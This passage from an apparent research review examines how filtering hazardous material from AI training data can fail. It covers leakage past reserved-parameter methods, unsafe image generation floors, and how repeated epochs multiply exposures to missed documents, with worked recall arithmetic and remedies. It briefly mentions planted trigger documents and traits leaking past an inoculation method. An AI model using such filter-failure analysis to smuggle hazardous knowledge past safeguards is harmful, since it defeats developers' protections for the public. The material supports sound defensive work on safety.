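Spanish stood in for the hazardous topic. The researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model for one epoch on 1.2 billion tokens of simple children's stories in English and Spanish, and hid the labels of a chosen share of the Spanish stories. With an ordinary filter, the model's Spanish improved quickly when even a few Spanish stories got through, but it improved much more slowly with the reserved parameters.

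They expressed the difference as leakage. When the classifier missed 20 percent of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, the final model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage is

965,000 / 144,000,000 = 0.7 percent

An ordinary filter has a leakage of 100 percent by definition, because the model learns from missed text as it would from any other. With the method, leakage in the 64-million-parameter model stayed below 2 percent when the classifier missed up to 40 percent of the Spanish text, though it was higher in smaller models. The method also weakened the model's English. With 1 percent of the Spanish missed, the model's English was about as good as that of a filtered model that had finished 80 percent of its training. When the classifier missed nothing, an ordinary filter removed Spanish just as well, so the method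 had no advantage to offset the weaker English.

A second experiment used a real classifier's mistakes. Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7 percent of the tokens. Wikipedia's own topic classifier gave each article a single label, so an article labeled as medicine or chemistry could still contain a lot of biology. The table shows how much less computing power an unfiltered model would need to match each result. Negative numbers mean it would need more.

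| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove biology articles | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Remove the related subjects too | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Reserved parameters | 99% | 38% | 5% |

In Rathi and Radford's units, 95 percent is a 20-fold slowdown and 99 percent is a 100-fold slowdown. Deleting the reserved parameters removed slightly more biology knowledge than the strict filter did and preserved far more knowledge of related subjects. The removal was also fairly hard to reverse. Bringing the model back to the level of an unfiltered one took 92 million tokens of further training on biology, the same amount as for the strict filter.

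Spanish is an easy case, though. It made up about 60 percent of the training tokens and shares little vocabulary with English, so the labeled stories could shape the reserved parameters thoroughly. Hazardous virology is a tiny part of any corpus and uses many of the same words as ordinary virology. Shilov and colleagues also chose the missed stories at random, so those stories closely resembled the labeled ones. Documents of a kind that a filter consistently misses might resemble the labeled examples much less. Roland and colleagues used more realistic subjects, including biology and nuclear physics, and found that the advantages of their version grew as model size increased from 48 million to 2 billion parameters.

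These experiments involved almost no repetition. The filtered Wikipedia runs had the same number of steps as the unfiltered one but less text, so removing biology made each remaining article appear about 4 percent more often. If missed documents do follow the labeled ones, extra epochs would mostly strengthen knowledge that the developer later deletes. That would make the method more attractive for repeated data, but nobody seems to have tested this.

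### Unsafe images

In *No Safe Dose*, a study of image generators, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) varied both the share of unsafe training data and the number of passes over it. They trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on sets of up to about 8 million captioned images. An automatic classifier had marked 1.2 percent of the images as unsafe, mostly for weapons, nudity, violence or sex. The researchers removed these images or added copies of them, then had each trained model generate 10,000 images.

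| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe share of generated images |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

As in the experiment with flipped labels, the first unsafe images had the largest effect. Nine tenths of the prompts were attempts to get unsafe images. On the harmless prompts, about 1 percent of each model's images were unsafe, whatever its training data.

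Each run lasted 100,000 steps with 256 images per step, or 25.6 million image views. That is about three passes over 8 million images but many more over a smaller set. The next table compares three models whose training sets were each 1.2 percent unsafe images, so each run included about 310,000 views of unsafe images.

| Training images | Passes over each image | Unsafe share of generated images |
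|---|---|---|
| 7.94 million | 3.2 | 20.6% |
| 1 million | 26 | 21.5% |
| 100,000 | 256 | 23.5% |

Training on 12,000 unsafe images 26 times each had about the same effect as training on 96,000 three times each. The difference between the first two rows could easily be chance. The rate in the last row is clearly higher, but Friedrich and colleagues think the small training set may have made that model worse in general.

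They also trained a model on a set with 0.6 percent unsafe images for twice the usual time, which doubled its exposures to each image from about three to six. Its rate of unsafe output rose only slightly, from 18.4 to 18.8 percent. By comparison, doubling the share of unsafe images to 1.2 percent raised the rate by 1.6 points. This result favors the view that the share of unsafe images matters more than the number of exposures. However, it comes from a single run, and the comparison starts at three exposures, by which point the model may already have learned most of what it could from the unsafe images.

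The model trained on no images marked unsafe still produced unsafe images 16.6 percent of the time. One explanation is that the classifier had missed some unsafe images. To test this, Friedrich and colleagues ran three more classifiers and kept only the images that all four rated as safe, which removed another 14.7 percent of the set. A new model trained on the remaining images still produced unsafe images 13.6 percent of the time. A majority of the extra classifiers had flagged only 1.0 percent of the original "safe" set, which the researchers consider far too little to explain the unsafe output that remained.

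Missed images could explain a small part of the floor. Friedrich and colleagues found that raising the unsafe share from 0 to 1.2 percent adds 4 points, so a missed share of 1 percent could plausibly account for the 3 points that stricter filtering removed. Chance could also account for them, because the average for retrained versions of the 0 percent model ranged from 14.5 to 19.3 percent. Either way, most of the floor remains. A set of real photographs, filtered with the original classifier, gave an even higher rate of 23.1 percent, so the floor isn't limited to the machine-made images in the main experiment. Replacing the component that interprets the prompt with one trained to ignore unsafe content lowered the floor to 9.6 percent. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the model can compose unsafe pictures from elements it learned in safe ones.

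A model three times as large gave almost the same results. Its output was unsafe 16.3 percent of the time after training on the filtered set and 19.7 percent of the time after training on the unfiltered set. Over this small range of model sizes, larger models did not learn more from the unsafe images.

The floor could be much lower for specific laboratory procedures than for images. A model that has seen people, kitchens and red paint can produce a bloody scene, and the classifier will count it as unsafe even if the details are wrong. A laboratory procedure works only if particular details are right, and a model can't work out an unpublished temperature or an unusual sequence of steps from harmless text, although general biology will let it fill some gaps.

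The flat result for repeated images is less reassuring for the same reason. Thousands of unsafe images reinforce one another, as the planted trigger documents did, but a model may need several exposures to learn a detail that appears in only one missed paper. The share of unsafe images was also far higher than the estimated 0.02 percent of pretraining text that the word list missed in *Deep Ignorance*, and nobody has measured how repetition affects image generators at such a low share.

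## A worked example: missed documents over several epochs

Repeating training data multiplies a model's exposures to the hazardous documents that a filter misses. In this example, which uses invented counts, a corpus contains 100,000 hazardous documents, all of them scientific papers. The filter has 98 percent recall, about what EleutherAI measured for its word list, so it misses 2,000 papers.

The model trains on each missed paper once per epoch, which gives 2,000 exposures in one epoch and 8,000 in four. If the developer also gives papers three times their natural weight, the model trains on each missed paper 12 times over the four epochs, for 24,000 exposures in total.

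### Equivalent recall

To judge that total, suppose a developer trains for one epoch with no extra weight. A filter that left 24,000 exposures in that run would have to miss 24,000 of the 100,000 papers, so its recall would be only 76 percent. In general,

equivalent recall = 1 − (1 − recall) × exposures per missed document

This treats the twelfth exposure as equal to the first. The effective-data formula of Muennighoff and colleagues gives later passes less value. With their constant of 15.4, twelve passes are worth

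1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−11/15.4)) = 8.9

passes over new text. The 2,000 papers then count as about 17,700 exposures, and the equivalent recall is 82 percent.

| Training | Exposures per missed paper | Total exposures | Equivalent recall | With the discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One epoch | 1 | 2,000 | 98% | 98% |
| Four epochs | 4 | 8,000 | 92% | 92.5% |
| Four epochs, triple weight | 12 | 24,000 | 76% | 82% |

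To get back to 2,000 exposures with 12 passes, the filter could miss only 167 papers, or one in 600 instead of one in 50. That requires a recall of about 99.8 percent, and the discount hardly changes this requirement.

A weaker filter, with 90 percent recall, misses 10,000 papers. Twelve passes over them make 120,000 exposures, more than the model would have had in one epoch with no filter. The two totals are equal at a recall of about 92 percent.

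The discount is only a rough guide to what a model learns from a hazardous paper, because it describes average loss, which doesn't always track factual knowledge. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), researchers trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model for 100 more epochs on documents about particular entities, such as places. Perplexity fell and then leveled off, while factual recall peaked after three to five epochs and then collapsed. If recall of missed papers followed the same pattern, the last several of the twelve passes would add nothing. But the discount could also be too large, since the Hubble models needed several copies of a passage before they showed any clear trace of it.

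### The unfiltered model repeats its papers too

Without a filter, the model would have 1.2 million exposures to hazardous papers, so the filtered model's 24,000 exposures are still 2 percent of that number. If knowledge grew in proportion to exposures, the filter would be as useful as before.

Knowledge can't grow in proportion forever, though, because a model that already knows a fact gains nothing from seeing it again. Suppose that after n exposures to a fact, a model knows it with probability 1 − e^(−n/10). Each fact appears in c hazardous papers, the filter misses each paper independently with probability m, and the model trains on each missed paper k times. The expected share of facts that the model knows is then

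1 − [1 − m × (1 − e^(−k/10))]^c

For an unfiltered model, m is 1. The table uses m = 0.02 for the filtered model.

| Papers stating each fact | Filtered, 1 pass | Filtered, 12 passes | Filtered, unlimited passes | Unfiltered, 1 pass | Unfiltered, 12 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 1.4% | 2% | 9.5% | 70% |
| 10 | 1.9% | 13% | 18% | 63% | 100% |
| 100 | 17% | 76% | 87% | 100% | 100% |

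When each fact appears in 100 papers, the unfiltered model learns nearly everything in one pass. The filtered model keeps learning on later passes, which narrows the gap between them from 83 percentage points to 24. When each fact appears in only one paper, the filtered model learns 2 percent as much as the unfiltered one however often the papers repeat, and the gap in percentage points widens with each pass.

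Repetition therefore undermines the filter mainly for facts that many papers state, which are also the facts a person could most easily find without a model. A detail from a single obscure paper stays well protected on average, unless that paper is one of the 2,000.

There is some evidence that real models have such a ceiling. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked them automatically. For the 16 models in their main analysis, accuracy followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against a combination of the logarithms of model size and of the number of publications on the topic. These two variables explain 60 percent of the variation.

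On such a curve, multiplying exposures by a fixed factor has the largest effect in the middle. The filter in the example cuts exposures fiftyfold, or by 1.7 powers of ten, and twelve passes restore 1.1 of them. In the middle of the curve, the filtered model would recover about 64 percent of what it had lost relative to an unfiltered model trained for one pass. An unfiltered model trained for twelve passes would gain about as much, so the gap between the two would narrow only once the unfiltered model got close to the ceiling. This assumes that another pass over a paper counts as much as another publication, which is doubtful because a new publication usually brings new facts, as Smith and colleagues point out. Recalling references is also very different from understanding a procedure.

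### Depth without breadth

Repetition can't teach a model facts that appear only in the papers the filter removed. The column for unlimited passes shows this limit. Even when ten papers state each fact, the filter removes all ten for 82 percent of the facts.

Equivalent recall doesn't reflect this difference. A filter with 76 percent recall leaves 24,000 different papers, each seen once, while the filter in the example leaves 2,000 papers, each seen twelve times. If ten papers state each fact, a model trained on the 24,000 papers would know 21 percent of the facts, and a model trained on the 2,000 would know 13 percent. A model learns 7.3 times as much from twelve passes over a paper as from one pass on this learning curve, so the example filter's equivalent recall, measured by knowledge, is about 85 percent.

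A different learning curve could reverse the comparison. Suppose that from one pass over a paper, a model learns 1 percent of the facts found nowhere else, and from twelve passes it learns 70 percent. The filtered model would then learn 2 percent of 70 percent, or 1.4 percent, of such facts, while an unfiltered model trained for one epoch would learn 1 percent. Whether learning rises faster or slower than the number of exposures depends on how much a model learns from its first pass over a paper, which nobody has measured for hazardous science.

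Studies of harmless facts mostly suggest that models learn a fact better when many passages mention it. *LMEnt* (2025) trained models with up to a billion parameters on Wikipedia for one to six epochs and tested them on questions about people, places and works. Of the indicators it compared, the number of passages mentioning both the subject and the answer best predicted whether a model answered correctly. Larger models did better on facts in at least 100 passages, but size made little difference for rarer ones.

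A model may also need some background in a subject before it can learn from a few papers on it. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, models learned little new about entities that had rarely appeared in their earlier training, and never learned some of them at all. A filter that removes 98 percent of the papers on a subject may make the remaining 2 percent harder to learn from, but ordinary biology text could supply part of the missing background.

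### Which papers get through

The example treats the missed papers as a random sample. But papers that a word list misses tend to use few technical terms or have badly extracted text, so a model probably learns less from them than from the average paper.

The missed documents may also be repeated less often, since a garbled document is unlikely to score well for quality and a forum post wouldn't appear in a collection of scientific papers. If half of the 2,000 missed documents came from ordinary web text with no extra weight, the model would see those 4 times each instead of 12. The total would be 1,000 × 12 + 1,000 × 4 = 16,000 exposures, and the equivalent recall would rise from 76 to 84 percent.

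However, a paper's apparent topic is an imperfect sign of how it will affect a model's abilities. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* warns that a classifier trained to recognize knowledge of a subject can overlook text that improves those abilities in less obvious ways. A methods paper on harmless organisms might be an example.

The arithmetic also changes if the filter's errors are systematic. Suppose the 100,000 papers cover 50 subtopics of equal size, and ten papers state each fact. If the filter misses 2 percent of the papers in every subtopic, the model learns 13 percent of the facts in each after twelve passes. If the filter misses one entire subtopic and catches everything else, its recall is still 98 percent, but the model learns practically all of that subtopic. It would know only 2 percent of the facts in the whole field, so it would score lower on a broad test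 than the model with scattered knowledge. Only a test with enough questions on each subtopic would reveal the problem.

### Comparing remedies

A developer could aim for 99.8 percent recall across the whole corpus, but catching the last few hazardous documents would also sacrifice useful material. Chen and colleagues found that overly aggressive filtering for weapons-related text mainly damaged ordinary chemistry and biology. Concentrating on the papers that repeat most may do less damage.

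To compare the options, suppose that 10 million papers remain in the upweighted source after filtering, including the 2,000 missed ones, and that the model trains on each paper 12 times. The table rests on further invented assumptions:

- The tenth of the papers that look most suspicious contains 1,500 of the 2,000 missed ones.
- A fifth of all papers, hazardous or not, are near-copies of another paper in the source.
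- Two of the twelve passes take place during annealing. A second check before that stage catches half of the missed papers and rejects 5 percent of all papers.

| Remedy | Hazardous exposures left | Distinct papers lost | Training on papers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove the most suspicious tenth | 6,000 | 10% | 10% |
| Train on that tenth only once | 7,500 | 0 | 9% |
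| Remove near-copies | 19,200 | almost none | 20% |
| Second check before annealing | 22,000 | 0 | 0.8% |

A stricter filter on upweighted sources reduces the count the most, but it also removes a million papers. If the developer makes up for them by repeating the rest more often, hazardous exposures rise again, from 6,000 to about 6,700.

The closest published test seems to be EleutherAI's, which gave scientific text extra weight during annealing. For one model, EleutherAI filtered the pretraining data with both the word list and the classifier, but filtered the annealing data with the word list alone. Compared with a model for which the classifier was used in both stages, this model scored 0.6 points lower on the cloze questions about the dangerous topic and 1.5 points higher on robust multiple choice. Differences this small could be due to chance, and these models trained for little more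 than one epoch.

Filtering with the word list alone, without the classifier's review, removed another 4.4 percent of the annealing documents. If all of those were academic texts, they would be about 10 percent of the academic documents in the mix. MMLU scores were also 0.8 to 1.6 points lower, depending on the filter used in pretraining.

Capping suspicious papers at one pass exposes the model to slightly more hazardous text than removing them would, but the model still sees every harmless paper among them. The cap seems better if most of what a model learns from ordinary science comes from the first pass. Removal is safer if a single pass over a hazardous paper already teaches a lot. The Olmo 3 team already sets the number of copies of each page according to its quality, and the same calculation could include a hazard score. The cap can't help with papers that never receive a score, such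 as those with fewer than two listed terms in EleutherAI's system.

The developer of Beam, a recent language model, already removes near-copies to limit memorization. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also describes filters for personal data and sexual content, as well as plans to detect individual harms more specifically. Removing near-copies discards almost no unique science, but the model loses some of the varied wording that helps it use what it has learned.

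If the developer removes copies before filtering, the one version that survives may be the one the filter misses. It is safer to run the filter on every version first and discard the whole group if it flags any of them, though this causes more false alarms.

**A second check before annealing.** Counted in exposures, this looks like the weakest remedy, since it prevents only 8 percent of them. But late exposures may matter more. Nguyen and colleagues found that the amount a model stores per exposure grew roughly as training time to the power 2.3. If papers followed the same law as their random strings, the last two of twelve evenly spaced passes would supply

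1 − (10/12)^3.3 = 45 percent

of what the model stores, and a check that caught half of the missed papers would prevent about 23 percent of it. That is a generous extrapolation from tiny models. *LMEnt* offers some support from real text, as its largest model learned the highest share of new facts in the last 20,000 steps, when the learning rate was lowest.

The check would take little computing power. By EleutherAI's accounting, running the classifier on the flagged annealing documents took about 0.025 percent of the operations used in training. Running it on every document in the mix would take about 0.26 percent, if the flagged ones were of average length. The check would have to include unflagged documents to catch any that the first filter missed, because a classifier that reviews only flagged documents can return some to the mix but can't remove more. Even a check of every document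 might not help, since the second step of Chen and colleagues' filter didn't.

Developers can also use the documents they have removed. *DETER* interrupted ordinary training every 50 steps for one step that made the model worse at predicting removed medical text. The model also got worse on medical text outside that set, so the method might counteract some of what a model learns from missed papers. A billion-parameter model trained this way needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with a model trained on unfiltered data, about 20 times as many as after filtering alone. The method removes no further science text, but it made the model somewhat worse at answering biology questions.

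### Errors that repeat with the data

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), a fine-tuning study, comes close to testing missed examples and repetition together. It examines a method that attaches a special instruction to training examples with an unwanted trait, so that the model shows the trait only when given that instruction. The researchers put some unwanted responses among the examples without the instruction, as if a filter had missed them. They chose these errors before repeating the examples, so each error recurred with every repeat, as a missed document does over several epochs. The unwanted trait leaked into the model's ordinary behavior at every error rate they tried, and more so at higher rates. Attaching the instruction to clean responses, the opposite error, made comparatively little difference. The experiment varied the error rate in a short second stage of training, and it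 measured behavior rather than knowledge.
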